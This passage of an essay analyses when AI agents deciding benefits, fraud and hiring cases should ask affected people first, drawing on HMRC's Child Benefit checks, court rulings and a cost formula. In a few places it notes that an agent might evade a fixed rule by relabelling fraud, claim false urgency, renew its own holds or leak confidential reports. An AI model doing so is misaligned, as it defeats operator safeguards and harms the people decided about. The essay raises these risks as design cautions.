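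If that is right, Article 22 didn't protect these families, because the decisions weren't solely automated. A lawyer could argue that they were, because temporary staff who suspend whatever the match returns add no more than Uber's reviewers in Kraków did. The audit doesn't record how often an official looked at a match and decided to leave the family alone, which is the figure needed to assess that argument.

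The pilot is a better test of human review than the work of the temporary staff. In the pilot, trained and experienced officers checked the payroll records of every match and removed the people they could clear, but they had no account from the families. Of those whose payments HMRC then suspended, 39% turned out to be eligible.

In an internal document obtained by The Detail, HMRC officials justified suspending payments first by saying that this protected public funds and had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us". This reasoning has some merit. During the pilot, HMRC invited claimants to telephone interviews, but so few attended that it abandoned the interviews. People who might ignore a letter will call when their money stops, and claimants made over 22,500 calls between August and February.

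Stopping payments to find out whether families are eligible, though, is harsh on those who are. HMRC can't say how long families waited on average to get their payments back. It had finished its enquiries into 76% of the eligible families by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. Because it stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, about 1,000 eligible families must have waited two months or longer. HMRC backdated the payments it reinstated, but that didn't help families buy groceries while they waited.

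The same internal document shows how hard it is for officials to correct their own confident expectations. In mid-November they still expected to find around 64% of the families ineligible. By the end of that month they had closed about half the cases and found 8% of those ineligible. The 8% figure was misleading too, since the people who replied quickly had nothing to hide, but it should have prompted some doubt.

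### The relaunch in March 2026

HMRC now writes to the family before suspending payments and allows a month for a reply. If none comes, it suspends the payments and allows another month before deciding. Officials check payroll records before sending anything, and the Home Office includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in its data. Claimants need two kinds of evidence instead of four. HMRC also replaced the 73 questions with a shorter initial form, and since April families have been able to send documents online.

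By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under this procedure and closed about 650. It found almost half of the 650 ineligible, which Marks compares with 39% in the 2025 rollout.

The whole improvement could come from HMRC's payroll check. The 39% for 2025 includes all the people with British payroll records, whom HMRC now removes before it writes to anyone. Without them, the 2025 figure is also about half (9,300 out of roughly 18,400). Marks himself credits the payroll check and better selection of cases.

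This is no criticism of asking first, which was never likely to change the share of ineligible people. Whether a family lives in Britain doesn't depend on the order in which HMRC does things. The order affects whether an eligible family keeps its income while HMRC finds out. Marks doesn't say how many eligible families replied within the month and never missed a payment, which we would need to know to measure that effect.

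The 650 closed cases are also a poor sample. HMRC was opening only 50 to 100 enquiries a week that spring, so many of the 4,100 were probably recent. Cases in which the family doesn't reply take at least two months to decide. In the 2025 rollout, the ineligible share rose from 8% in December to 41% in February as HMRC worked through the slower cases.

A better comparison might have come from about 370 enquiries that HMRC opened at the end of October 2025 without suspending anyone. They began within weeks of the others and used the same travel data. But the National Audit Office mentions them only in notes and gives no outcomes, and HMRC had also given this group a payroll check and a shorter letter. A clean test would be to draw up one list of flagged families, ask a random half of them before suspension, and otherwise treat everyone alike. Nobody has yet run this test, though an operator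 with an AI agent could do so fairly easily.

HMRC expects to save less than the £350 million over five years that it originally forecast. To make up some of the difference, it is considering a longer search period again, this time with a safeguard to exclude absences that ended before the family claimed. Before it starts, the operator should compare the savings from acting early with the harm to eligible families.

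### What later evidence reversed

Asking once doesn't prevent every error. All the pilot claimants whom HMRC judged ineligible had first received a letter asking for proof, but around 14% of them later won on appeal, according to The Detail.

In the 2025 rollout, claimants who lost could ask HMRC to look at its decision again, a step called mandatory reconsideration. By April, HMRC had reopened 507 cases this way. Its count of ineligible claimants fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as the results came in. In notes to the earlier figures, Marks attributes such changes to the extra evidence people provided.

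The 14% is a share of everyone HMRC had refused, so the comparable figure in *Mathews* is the overall reversal rate of 3.3%, not the 58.6% among people who appealed. Treating unchallenged refusals as correct is more reasonable here than for most benefits, because someone who really has moved to Spain has little reason to appeal.

The reversals suggest that even when an agent asks for the person's side first, its decision needs a later review that accepts new evidence. A reply that arrives late or with the wrong document attached can still contain the material fact.

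### An interview in place of a CV

Researchers have used random assignment, which HMRC's figures lack, to study hiring. In *Better Together* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues divided about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job between ordinary CV screening and a structured video interview with an AI system. Those who passed either stage then had the same human interview, with interviewers who didn't know which route they had taken. About 53% of the candidates from the AI interview passed the human interview, against 29% of those from CV screening.

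This large gap fits the idea that a CV leaves out much of what an employer needs to know. But the trial changed who assessed the applicants as well as what information they had, so it doesn't prove that hearing from applicants caused the improvement. The AI system might have chosen better than the screeners even from the CVs.

The interview also differed from a hearing in the courts' sense, because it let applicants show their ability but didn't tell them the case against them. A woman with a two-year gap in her work history, for example, needs to know that the gap is counting against her. The pass rates cover only the people each method let through, but a prior hearing is supposed to rescue good applicants whom the employer would otherwise turn away. To count them, the researchers would have had to send some rejected applicants to the final interview too.

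The trial weakens employers' long-standing objection that they can't talk to everyone who applies. An AI system can now talk to thousands of applicants for one vacancy, so that objection no longer justifies deciding from the CV alone.

### Being heard and accepting the result

Lord Reed's other argument for hearings was about respect, and psychologists have tested a version of it. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave students a task with a target. One group could give their views before the experimenter set the target, another could give them only afterwards, when they could no longer affect it, and a third had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it as less fair, but still fairer than those who had no say.

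The result supports asking first, but people felt better treated even when their words could make no difference. A company could therefore add a chat window that has no effect on decisions, watch its fairness ratings rise, and conclude that its hearings work. Operators can't use satisfaction scores to distinguish real hearings from fake ones, so someone has to check whether answers ever change decisions.

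Students with a work target had little to lose, and a person decided their case. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked members of the public to evaluate descriptions of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. People generally thought the AI judge was less fair, but the gap narrowed when it held a hearing and when its decisions were easier to understand.

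More surprisingly, they attribute the gap mainly to doubts about whether the AI judge would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly, and less to a feeling that the parties couldn't have their say. If that holds outside the experiment, an agent won't win people over merely by inviting comments. People would want to see that it had considered their answer, for instance because the decision addresses the stopover in Dublin. However, the participants were reading about other people's cases, and none of them had had their own income stopped.

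The families in the Child Benefit case had lost money, and some were also angry about being asked at all. Craven called it "a very big ask" to make her prove something HMRC should have sorted out for itself. Simon Pilbrow, whose payments stopped because of a five-day holiday he had taken in Vienna two years earlier, told The Detail that he was "absolutely raging" about being made to show he lived in Britain. He worked at Tesco, so HMRC could have found his job in its payroll records.

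HMRC has pointed out that complaints stayed low and it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people, by April 2026. This is weak evidence of acceptance, because a parent who has spent two weeks collecting bank statements and now has the money back may not want to contact HMRC again.

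## Working out whether to ask in a given case

If HMRC had written to families before suspending their Child Benefit in 2025, it would have paid about 9,000 ineligible claimants for roughly another month. It would also have spared thousands of eligible families a gap in their income. An operator can compare costs like these with five quantities:

- p, the chance that the flag is false;
- r, the chance that a wrongly flagged person's reply shows that it is false;
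- H, the harm that a wrongful action does until someone corrects it;
- L, the loss from waiting when the flag is right;
- C, the cost of asking, including the affected person's time.

The agent should ask before acting when

p·r·H > (1 − p)·L + C

The left side is the expected harm that asking first prevents. The right side is the expected downside of asking first, which includes the delay in cases where the flag was right and the burden of the question itself.

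### Deriving the rule

Suppose the agent acts at once. With probability p the flag is false and the person suffers H, so the expected harm is p·H. If the agent asks first, a wrongly flagged person still suffers H whenever the reply fails to clear things up, which adds p·(1 − r)·H. The operator also loses L whenever the flag was right, and pays C every time. Asking first is therefore better when

p·H > p·(1 − r)·H + (1 − p)·L + C

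and subtracting p·(1 − r)·H from both sides gives the rule.

Decision theorists have used this method, called value of information, since the 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents that ask their users questions. The agent estimates how much better its best action would be, on average, if it had an answer than if it acted now. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In one pair of tests, identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10, so the same amount of doubt justified more questions about the patient. Across all tasks, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

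Other common methods don't account for the stakes. An agent with a confidence threshold asks whenever its confidence drops below, say, 90%, whether the decision concerns a parking permit or somebody's home. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes rewarding an agent for questions whose answers move it closer to the user's true goal. That is a sensible way to train a shopping assistant, but the reward doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

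A fact is worth asking about only if it could change the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) tested agents on planning tasks in which a person held facts missing from the records. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of maltose changes the best recipe, but the true price of glucose syrup only lowers the profit, so asking for it gains nothing. The models were poor at telling these two kinds of fact apart, uncovering 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't.

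More reasoning may not fix this. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. They seemed to use the extra effort to improve their answers instead of considering whether they needed more information. An operator that wants an agent to make this comparison should probably build it into the agent.

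The same researchers found that asking is worth less when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. In the rule, quick correction lowers H. But their users see what the agent has done and can object immediately, while a rejected job applicant may never learn that her career gap counted against her. Later review lowers H only if the affected person finds out about the mistake and can get it fixed quickly.

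### The same quantities in *Mathews*

The three factors that American judges weigh under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) fit the rule fairly well. The private interest is H, the risk of error under the existing procedure is p, and the probable value of an extra safeguard is r. The government's interest covers the rest of the formula, since Powell's opinion counted the administrative cost of more hearings and the expense of paying ineligible people while they waited.

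Powell also doubted that the government would recover much of the money it overpaid, so an operator shouldn't assume that waiting costs nothing. He expected most people to ask for a hearing if their benefits continued until it was held. Someone who knows she is ineligible has a reason to reply on the last possible day, so the deadline largely determines L.

H also depends on how long it takes to correct a mistake. At the time of *Mathews*, a claimant who lost disability benefits and later won at a hearing would have waited more than a year. The government then paid the missed benefits, but a claimant who had been evicted in the meantime would still have lost their home.

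Powell also held that procedures should reflect the risk of error in cases generally, not in rare exceptions. For an agent, this means estimating p from the outcomes of earlier cases with the same kind of flag, not from its confidence in the current case.

But he never assigned numbers to the factors. The parties' cost estimates varied widely, and he concluded only that the extra cost "would not be insubstantial".

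### False answers that the agent believes

Some people whose flags are right will lie, and the agent will believe some of them. Let f be the chance that this happens when the flag is right, and F the further loss from leaving the matter uncorrected. The rule becomes

p·r·H > (1 − p)·(L + f·F) + C

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't need this term, because they assume that the agent and the person it questions want the same thing. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on attacks against an agent's memory, comes closer. In its model, an agent should ask when its chance of being wrong if it doesn't ask exceeds the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the answers. If the agent would be wrong 10% of the time and the answers are wrong 15% of the time, the agent does better not to ask.

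That model treats an answer as equally likely to be wrong in either direction. In benefit cases, some people who live in Spain will claim to live in Leeds, but almost nobody will do the reverse, so it's better to keep r and f separate. The model also makes the agent follow whatever answer it gets, but an agent can do better by weighing the answer against the file.

Only falsehoods that succeed because the agent asked first belong in f. A lie that the operator would also accept in a later review is excluded, because the liar would get the money either way.

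### Child Benefit: search the records, then ask

In the 2025 rollout, 14,156 of the 23,166 cases that HMRC had resolved by April 2026 involved eligible families, so p was 0.61. *HMRC-administered benefits and rates for 2026/27* gives the previous year's weekly rate for an only child as £26.05, or about £113 a month. L is therefore about £113 if the family has a month to reply and HMRC never recovers the overpayment. (At the current rate it would be £117.) The other two values, r = 0.8 and C = £10, are assumptions.

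With these numbers, asking first is worthwhile if

0.61 × 0.8 × H > 0.39 × £113 + £10

which means that H must exceed about £110.

Checking payroll records first would have left 17,839 resolved cases, of which 8,829 involved eligible families. That lowers p to 0.495 and raises the break-even harm to about £170.

The check weakens the case for asking because a larger share of the remaining flags are right. It is still worth doing because it clears thousands of families without a letter or a wait. If an agent does the calculation before it searches, it counts corrections that the operator's own database could have supplied as benefits of asking. The agent should therefore search the operator's records first, then use the value of p after that search to work out whether to ask.

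Whether H exceeds £170 depends on the family. A family that missed two months of payments went without about £226, which HMRC later repaid. A couple with savings might hardly notice, but a single parent who falls behind on the rent could easily suffer more than £170 of harm. The average harm is likely to be higher among the families left after the payroll check, many of whom are probably self-employed or living on benefits.

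The time families spent collecting bank statements doesn't count towards H here, because they would have had to collect them in either order. HMRC sent every family a letter anyway, so sending it earlier would have added almost no cost. Without the £10, the break-even harm after the payroll check is about £145.

The result is sensitive to the other values as well:

| Change to the calculation after the payroll check | Break-even H |
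|---|---|
| None (p = 0.495, r = 0.8, L = £113, C = £10) | £170 |
| p = 0.39, as in the 2024 pilot | £260 |
| r = 0.5 | £270 |
| A two-week deadline (L = £52) | £90 |

An r of 0.8 may be too high. When Tang and colleagues had people respond to an agent's faulty plan, 43% of the replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, even though those people had no reason to withhold it. But they were responding to a plan, whereas a claimant who reads that HMRC has no record of her return flight knows exactly what to explain.

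Across the whole rollout, another month's payment to the 9,010 claimants HMRC found ineligible would have cost about £1 million, assuming one child each. HMRC put its gross savings from the same cases at £60 million, according to the National Audit Office, so asking first would have used up less than 2% of the savings.

Believing false answers could cost far more. The £60 million works out at about £6,300 for each ineligible claimant. If HMRC wrongly cleared 2,000 people after it began accepting confirmation by telephone, as the pilot's results would imply, it gave up more than £12 million. What HMRC accepted as evidence therefore mattered much more to its budget than whether it wrote to people before or after suspending payment. An operator worried about lies should ask for better proof before it stops asking people first.

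The rule assumes that the agent would act if it didn't ask. When most flags are false, the alternative to asking may be to drop the case. In Northern Ireland, about nine in ten of the families HMRC questioned were eligible, but each letter still had an expected return of roughly £600, so dropping every case would have been expensive. HMRC did better by splitting the group. It stopped questioning people who had travelled to Ireland. In April 2026 it resumed enquiries about those who had flown elsewhere, because their rate of ineligibility was similar to the rest of the UK's.

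### Bank fraud: hold the payment, then ask

In a hypothetical example, a bank has 100,000 accounts, of which 500 (0.5%) are fraudulent. Its fraud detection system flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 2% of the honest ones. That produces 450 correct flags and 1,990 false ones, so 82% of the flags are false. Most are false because honest accounts outnumber fraudulent ones by 199 to 1, not because the system is especially bad.

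Asking before freezing an account can cost a bank more than it saves, even when p, the chance that a flagged customer is honest, is 0.82. Suppose a wrongful freeze does £150 of harm, nine in ten honest customers clear themselves when asked, and a message costs £2. Suppose also that if the account stays open while the bank waits for an answer, a fraudster moves £2,000 out of it. The expected benefit of asking first is then about £110 per flag, and the expected cost is about £370. If the other figures stay the same, asking first costs more than it saves whenever L, the amount a fraudster would take, is above roughly £590.

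Instead of freezing the account or leaving it open, the bank can hold the suspicious payment for four hours, ask the customer about it, and then decide whether to freeze the account. Suppose the hold harms an honest customer by £5 on average and cuts the loss from each fraudulent account to £20.

| Policy for 2,440 flags | Harm to honest customers | Fraud losses | Messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
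| Freeze at once | £298,500 | £0 | £0 | £298,500 |
| Ask while the account stays open | £29,850 | £900,000 | £4,880 | £934,730 |
| Hold the payment, ask, then decide | £39,800 | £9,000 | £4,880 | £53,680 |

The agent in effect applies the rule twice. It places the hold without asking, because the hold does little harm and the money could be gone in minutes. Once the hold is in place, L is small, so the agent should ask before the freeze.

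This works only while the hold is short. A three-day hold is almost as likely as a freeze to stop someone paying the rent, so the £5 would no longer be a fair estimate. False answers are also a serious problem, because a thief who controls the account may control the phone too. With the hold in place, asking stops being worthwhile if more than about 29% of fraudsters give an answer the bank believes. So the bank should contact the customer through a channel that a thief couldn't easily use.

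### Hiring: a question about a career gap

These numbers are also assumptions. An employer will look at the top fifty applicants for a job, and its agent has ranked sixty people outside the top fifty because of an unexplained career gap. Of those sixty, 30% would have made the top fifty if the employer had known the reason for the gap. If asked, 70% of that group would send a reply showing that they belong there. The message costs £2, including five minutes of the applicant's time, and a two-day wait costs £1.

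H is the difficult quantity to estimate. A woman who was caring for her father may lose a real chance of a job, worth perhaps £1,000 to her. But if asking her moves her up to fortieth place, whoever was fiftieth drops out and loses about the same chance. If we count only the applicants, asking moves the loss from one person to another, so H is close to zero.

The employer gains from the swap because it gets a better candidate. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile if each correct swap is worth more than about £13. The figure rises to £19 if one in ten of the other applicants wrongly gets a place by giving a false explanation that the agent believes. Either figure is trivial for most jobs, so efficiency alone easily justifies an automated question.

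Asking also raises a question of fairness between applicants. The person who drops to fifty-first isn't wronged if she made the shortlist only because someone else's file was incomplete. But she would have a fair complaint if her own application also lacked a fact and nobody asked her about it. So the agent should ask everyone near the cutoff whose ranking depends on something unexplained, and give them all the same deadline.

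An employer with no evidence that career gaps predict poor work should stop counting them against applicants. The employer loses nothing by doing this, and applicants no longer have to tell the software of a company they don't know about an illness to explain a gap.

### Weaknesses of the calculation

Under the rule, a hearing has value only if it changes the result. English courts have resisted this view. Tindal mentions a 2024 case in which another judge read *Osborn* as ruling out a "results-led approach" to hearings, a description that closely fits p·r·H. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw similarly criticised *Mathews*, the American version, for concentrating on technique at the expense of the values that due process is supposed to protect.

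An operator can meet part of this objection by counting more consequences in H. According to *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law*, Lord Reed pointed out that prisoners who feel unfairly treated lose motivation and respect for authority, which may eventually affect public safety. The operator could try to estimate these effects. But if people have a claim to a say in what others do to them, they have it even when they would bear the decision quietly and cause no trouble afterwards, so no value of H captures that claim.

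The operator also has a reason to underestimate H, because it pays L and C from its own budget while the affected person bears most of H. HMRC, for example, estimated a return of 14 to 1 on its Child Benefit enquiries. The National Audit Office explains that this return is the fraud and error prevented for each pound spent on preventing it, so it leaves out income lost by eligible families. HMRC tracked the losses it prevented but had no direct measures of claimants' experience. In effect, it estimated H at zero, and an operator that applies the rule with H at zero will never ask.

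Operators may also overestimate C. The UKSC Blog quotes Lord Reed's remark in *Osborn* that procedures which improve decisions are "less costly than they may appear". For example, a letter that prevents a wrongful suspension also avoids the phone calls and the appeal that would have followed.

Estimates also go out of date. *Adaptable Due Process* argues that American welfare has changed enough since the 1970s that courts may need to reweigh the *Mathews* factors. More recipients now work, so attending a hearing can put their jobs at risk, which raises C for them. Agencies also cut off benefits through automated decisions that are hard to challenge, so mistakes last longer, which raises H.

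Often nobody knows p. In *Mathews* the parties put the reversal rate anywhere from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. With the other Child Benefit values unchanged, the break-even harm is about £4,500 at the lower rate and about £120 at the higher one, so an operator could justify almost any policy by choosing which rate to use.

Even HMRC's p, which is based on thousands of completed enquiries, could be too high or too low, because some families never replied and HMRC accepted weaker proof by telephone.

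An operator that never asks will never learn that its p is wrong, because a wrongly flagged person who doesn't appeal looks the same as a correct flag. The rule leaves out this benefit of asking, since it counts only how an answer helps in the current case. The operator should therefore ask about a new flag more often than the formula suggests, at least until it has enough outcomes to estimate p.

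### A fixed floor

These weaknesses mostly lead to asking too rarely. Correcting every estimate would be difficult, and an operator that wanted to avoid asking could always dispute the corrections. It is simpler to take the most serious decisions out of the calculation. An agent should ask before making a finding of dishonesty or taking away income a person lives on, unless the case falls under an exception the operator stated in advance.

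Accusations of dishonesty belong in the floor because a discrepancy in a file, as in *Balajigari*, is weak evidence of what the person knew or meant. Powell thought written medical reports were enough in disability cases partly because those cases seldom raised questions of credibility or truthfulness. An accusation of fraud raises almost only those questions. The harm of a lasting fraud label is also hard to estimate.

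Asking before this kind of finding also does little harm. The hold is what stops money leaving the bank, not the fraud label, and it can stay in place for a short time while the customer answers. L for the label alone is therefore close to zero.

Loss of subsistence income belongs in the floor for the reasons Brennan gave in *Goldberg*. People may have nothing to live on while they wait for a mistake to be corrected, and little means of contesting it. An agent often won't know how much someone depends on a payment, so the operator should decide by category. Means-tested benefits would count automatically, as would a driver's account with the platform that provides most of his work. Child Benefit is harder to place because families on good incomes receive it too. An operator could count it for families that also receive a means-tested benefit.

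This part of the floor can be expensive. Suppose only 1% of the flags on a benefit are false, and r, L and C are the same as in the Child Benefit example. Asking first costs about £122 per case, and the agent has to ask 125 people to spare one of them a wrongful suspension, so the cost is about £15,000 for each person spared. Powell warned that the cost of protecting people who are probably undeserving "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving", which is true in a program with a fixed budget.

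Still, few operators could show that only 1% of their flags are false, and those that could might shorten the wait. A ten-day deadline reduces the cost to just under £6,000. Some people will think that is still too much to pay to keep one family's income uninterrupted. People who believe the other 124 were also entitled to respond will see much more benefit in the spending.

The floor works only if the agent can't reason its way out of it. The operator should therefore tie it to the type of action, regardless of the agent's estimate of p. The operator should also define dishonesty by its consequences. If the floor applied only to the word "fraud", an agent could write "deliberately inconsistent information" instead and close the account without asking anyone.

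## When the agent should act first, or has no way to ask

An operator that requires its agent to ask the affected person before the most serious decisions still needs exceptions for emergencies, cases where the law requires secrecy, questions with no useful answer, and agents that can't contact anyone. Each exception needs a condition that someone can check afterwards and some other protection for the person who wasn't asked first.

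| Situation | Condition | What replaces the prior hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent harm | Serious harm is likely before the person could answer | A short, reversible hold and an immediate invitation to respond |
| Asking would defeat the purpose | A warning would help the person evade the action, or would reveal a confidential report | Neutral questions about the facts, review by trained staff, and a hearing once secrecy ends |
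| No answer could matter | The result follows from a verified fact and nobody has any discretion | Notice of that fact and a quick way to correct it |
| No channel | The agent can't contact the person or isn't allowed to | No adverse action until somebody who can ask has asked |

### Urgent harm

In August 1992, Pennsylvania state police arrested Richard Homar, a police officer at East Stroudsburg University, during a drug raid at a family friend's home. They charged him the same day, and the university immediately suspended him without pay. Homar argued that the university should have heard him first. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997).

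The justices thought the state had a strong interest in immediately suspending a police officer charged with a felony. They also relied on the fact that an independent body had arrested and charged him, so the university wasn't acting on a hunch. A suspension, unlike a dismissal, leaves officials time to change their minds. A short delay in hearing the employee's side could even help him, because officials would learn more about the charges before making a lasting decision.

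An agent's flag usually lacks that independent support. Even a fraud score of 0.97 is the operator's suspicion, whereas a report of a stolen card comes from the customer, who knows something about what happened.

The university still had to hear Homar promptly after suspending him. The criminal charges ended on 1 September, but the university did not hear his side until 18 September. The Court observed that the risk of a mistaken suspension had risen substantially once the charges were gone, and left a lower court to decide whether the university had acted quickly enough. The Court had earlier accepted a 90-day wait for a suspended bank president, but a grand jury had indicted him. An agent that acts first in an emergency should therefore keep checking whether its reason for acting still exists.

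The meeting on 18 September was also a poor hearing. Officials told Homar that the police had supplied "very serious" information, but they didn't tell him it included a confession he had allegedly made, so he couldn't respond to it. Five days later, the university cited the confession when it demoted him to groundskeeper.

A British case shows that an authority can mistake an important decision for an urgent one. In October 2009 the Treasury ordered the British financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The bank received no warning. It estimated its lost revenue at about $25 million a year, and it couldn't draw on €183 million it had deposited with its part-owned London subsidiary.

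In the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), six of the nine justices held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before making its order. They accepted that an authority need not do so if a statute excludes the duty, or if consultation would be impractical or would frustrate the purpose of the measure. None of these exceptions applied. The bank could rearrange its affairs as easily after the order as before it, so a warning wouldn't have helped it evade the order. The Treasury could also have shown the bank the material it later had to disclose in court.

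The order would have lapsed after 28 days without Parliament's approval, and the bank could challenge it in the High Court. The majority found the right to go to court inadequate because the order did its damage immediately. The dissenting justices replied that Parliament had laid down a detailed procedure without a prior hearing, and that judging each case separately would put the Treasury in an unduly difficult position. Case-by-case judgment is a reasonable worry with agents too, because a language model can argue plausibly that almost any case is urgent. The operator can avoid much of this difficulty by listing in advance the kinds of emergency that justify acting first.

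To draw up that list, it can ask what a warning would let someone do, and how quickly they could do it. A thief with a stolen banking password can empty the account in minutes. A family that no longer qualifies for Child Benefit can collect another month's payment, which costs the government money but isn't an emergency.

### Holding the position while the person answers

When the danger is real, a short hold can often stop it before anyone decides the case, as in the bank fraud example. The agent should ask for the customer's side straight away and, if the law allows, tell them the reason for the hold. The hold should cover as little as possible. If the agent suspects a £3,000 transfer to a new payee is fraudulent, the customer should still be able to buy food with the same account.

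The hold should also expire automatically unless a staff member renews it and records a reason. If the agent can renew its own four-hour hold, it can keep an account frozen for a month without any person having decided to freeze it.

Whether the effects of a hold can be reversed depends on the person's circumstances. A four-hour delay to a transfer between savings accounts does almost no damage, but the same delay on the day someone is due to complete a house purchase could make them lose the house. The agent can't always tell from the file which situation the person is in, so the invitation needs to offer a fast way to reach a human for anyone who replies that the hold itself is causing serious harm.

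The order of the steps also matters. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, describes an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Models cancelled first, then found that no suitable seat existed. An agent that closes an account before asking the customer to explain makes the same mistake, because it takes a hard-to-undo step before gathering the information that might have stopped it.

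### Reports the customer must not hear about

Banks have to report suspected money laundering to the authorities, and telling the customer about the report can be a crime. In Britain, section 333A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* prohibits people in the regulated sector, which includes banks and many solicitors, from disclosing a report if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. The Law Society's guide for solicitors, *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation*, gives the maximum sentence as two years in prison. It adds that people don't commit this offence if they neither know nor suspect that the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation.

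In *R v Osmond* (2026), the Court of Appeal considered for the first time the related offence of disclosing that an investigation is under way. William Osmond, a solicitor, had told a client that the Serious Fraud Office was asking about a London property deal, and discussed with him how to answer. According to Burges Salmon's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA “tipping off” offence*, Osmond argued that the client already knew of a widely publicised investigation into a mining company. The judges held that the inquiry into the property deal could count as a separate investigation, which the client hadn't known about. Prosecutors also didn't need to prove that the disclosure had done any actual damage. An agent therefore can't assume that a message is safe just because the customer already knows about an investigation.

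The American rule, set out in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, prohibits banks from disclosing a suspicious activity report or anything that would reveal one, but it doesn't prohibit them from discussing the underlying facts. One ground for a report is a transaction of $5,000 or more that is unusual for the customer and for which the bank "knows of no reasonable explanation" after examining the available facts. If a bank asks a retired teacher about a sudden $40,000 deposit, it may learn that she inherited the money, and may then have nothing to report. Banks normally have 30 days to file, which leaves time to ask, but they must telephone the authorities immediately about ongoing laundering.

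Banks had been unsure how much they could say to customers. In September 2026 American regulators responded with FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which confirmed that banks may typically ask about the purpose of a transaction, the source of the money and who is sending or receiving it. Banks may also tell a customer that a restriction or closure may be related to suspected fraud, even if a well-informed customer could guess from the facts that the bank had filed a suspicious activity report. The law firm Sidley points out that the statement doesn't require banks to give any particular explanation.

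British practice is stricter about explanations. In one of the Law Society's examples, a solicitor is worried by a client who wants to sell a grocery store for far less than its cash flow suggests it is worth. The solicitor can question the client about the sale, provided he doesn't first say he is considering a report. Once he has made the report, he can't tell the client why the sale is delayed.

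| Message to the customer | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| "What was this payment for?" | Typically allowed | Allowed as an ordinary enquiry |
| "We have restricted your account because of suspected fraud." | Typically allowed | Risky after a report |
| "We have reported this payment to the authorities." | Prohibited | An offence if it is likely to prejudice an investigation |

An agent that drafts customer messages could break these rules by trying to help. If it can read the whole case file, it may tell a customer that a transfer is waiting for permission from the National Crime Agency, which receives British reports. It could also reveal a report through a pattern in its answers. Suppose customers ask whether the bank has reported them, and the agent answers "no" when it hasn't and "I can't discuss that" when it has. Anyone who compares the two answers can work out what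 the second one means.

The best precaution is to keep reports, and notes about them, away from the agent that writes to customers. The agent needs the transaction details and a list of reasons it may give, and it should answer questions about reports in the same words for everybody. Refusing to discuss reports is also more honest than falsely denying that one exists. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the AI company uses to train its Claude models, lets Claude withhold information but says it should basically never lie. The bank still faces legal risk if the agent makes a mistake. It is unclear whose knowledge or suspicion would count under the British offence when software writes the message. Burges Salmon notes that a company may now be liable if a senior manager commits the offence.

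The need to keep a report secret doesn't justify every action that follows. India's Supreme Court allowed banks to report suspected crimes without a hearing, but not to classify an account as fraudulent without one. If a bank needs to restrict an account and can't tell the customer why, trained staff should review the evidence first. They should also set a date to check whether secrecy is still necessary, and hear the customer's side when it isn't.

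Innocent people will still face some delays that nobody can explain to them. In another of the Law Society's examples, a solicitor is satisfied that his client, who runs a beauty franchise, has done nothing wrong. He suspects the other side's solicitor has made a report, but he can't tell her that this is probably why her deal has stalled.

### Rules that leave nothing to discuss

The university in Homar's case also argued that a hearing would have been pointless, because an order from the state's governor required it to suspend any employee charged with a felony. The US Supreme Court agreed that if the order left no choice, the only relevant fact would be whether police had charged Homar, which the university could verify independently. But the justices assumed the university did have a choice when they decided the case.

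Sometimes an agent doesn't need to ask because a fixed rule decides the outcome. If a parking permit lapses on 31 March unless the holder pays, and the council's accounts show no payment, an agent can let it lapse after sending a reminder. But this exception gives organizations a reason to adopt rigid rules. An employer that lets managers consider criminal records case by case has to listen to applicants. It could claim there was nothing to hear if it rejected everyone with a record. An operator could create the exception for itself by adding "always reject" to the agent's instructions.

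Rules also look more mechanical than they are to an agent that sees only the file. Suppose a charity's agent rejects a grant application because it arrived at 17:04, after a 17:00 deadline. The recorded time is correct and the rule has no stated exceptions, but the applicant might reply that the charity's website was down from 16:50.

Before exempting a rule from the requirement to ask, the operator should try to write down a truthful answer from the affected person that would change the result. "That isn't me", "I paid on the 30th" and "I was in hospital" are worth trying on any rule. If one of them would change the result, and the operator can't rule it out from its own records, the agent should ask. People who know the rule's exceptions should do this in advance, because an agent looking at a single file will tend to consider only the answers the file suggests.

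### An agent with only a file

Many agents can't ask the affected person for their side. An operator may give an agent a folder of 200 housing claims to assess overnight, but no email account or phone number. The operator may also forbid contact for a good reason. For example, a letter about a woman's separate address could alert an abusive partner.

When an agent has no way to ask, it could leave the case undecided. This works well for someone who keeps what they have in the meantime, such as a tenant whose housing payments continue. It works badly for someone waiting for a first payment, or for a job applicant whose application is still undecided when interviews begin.

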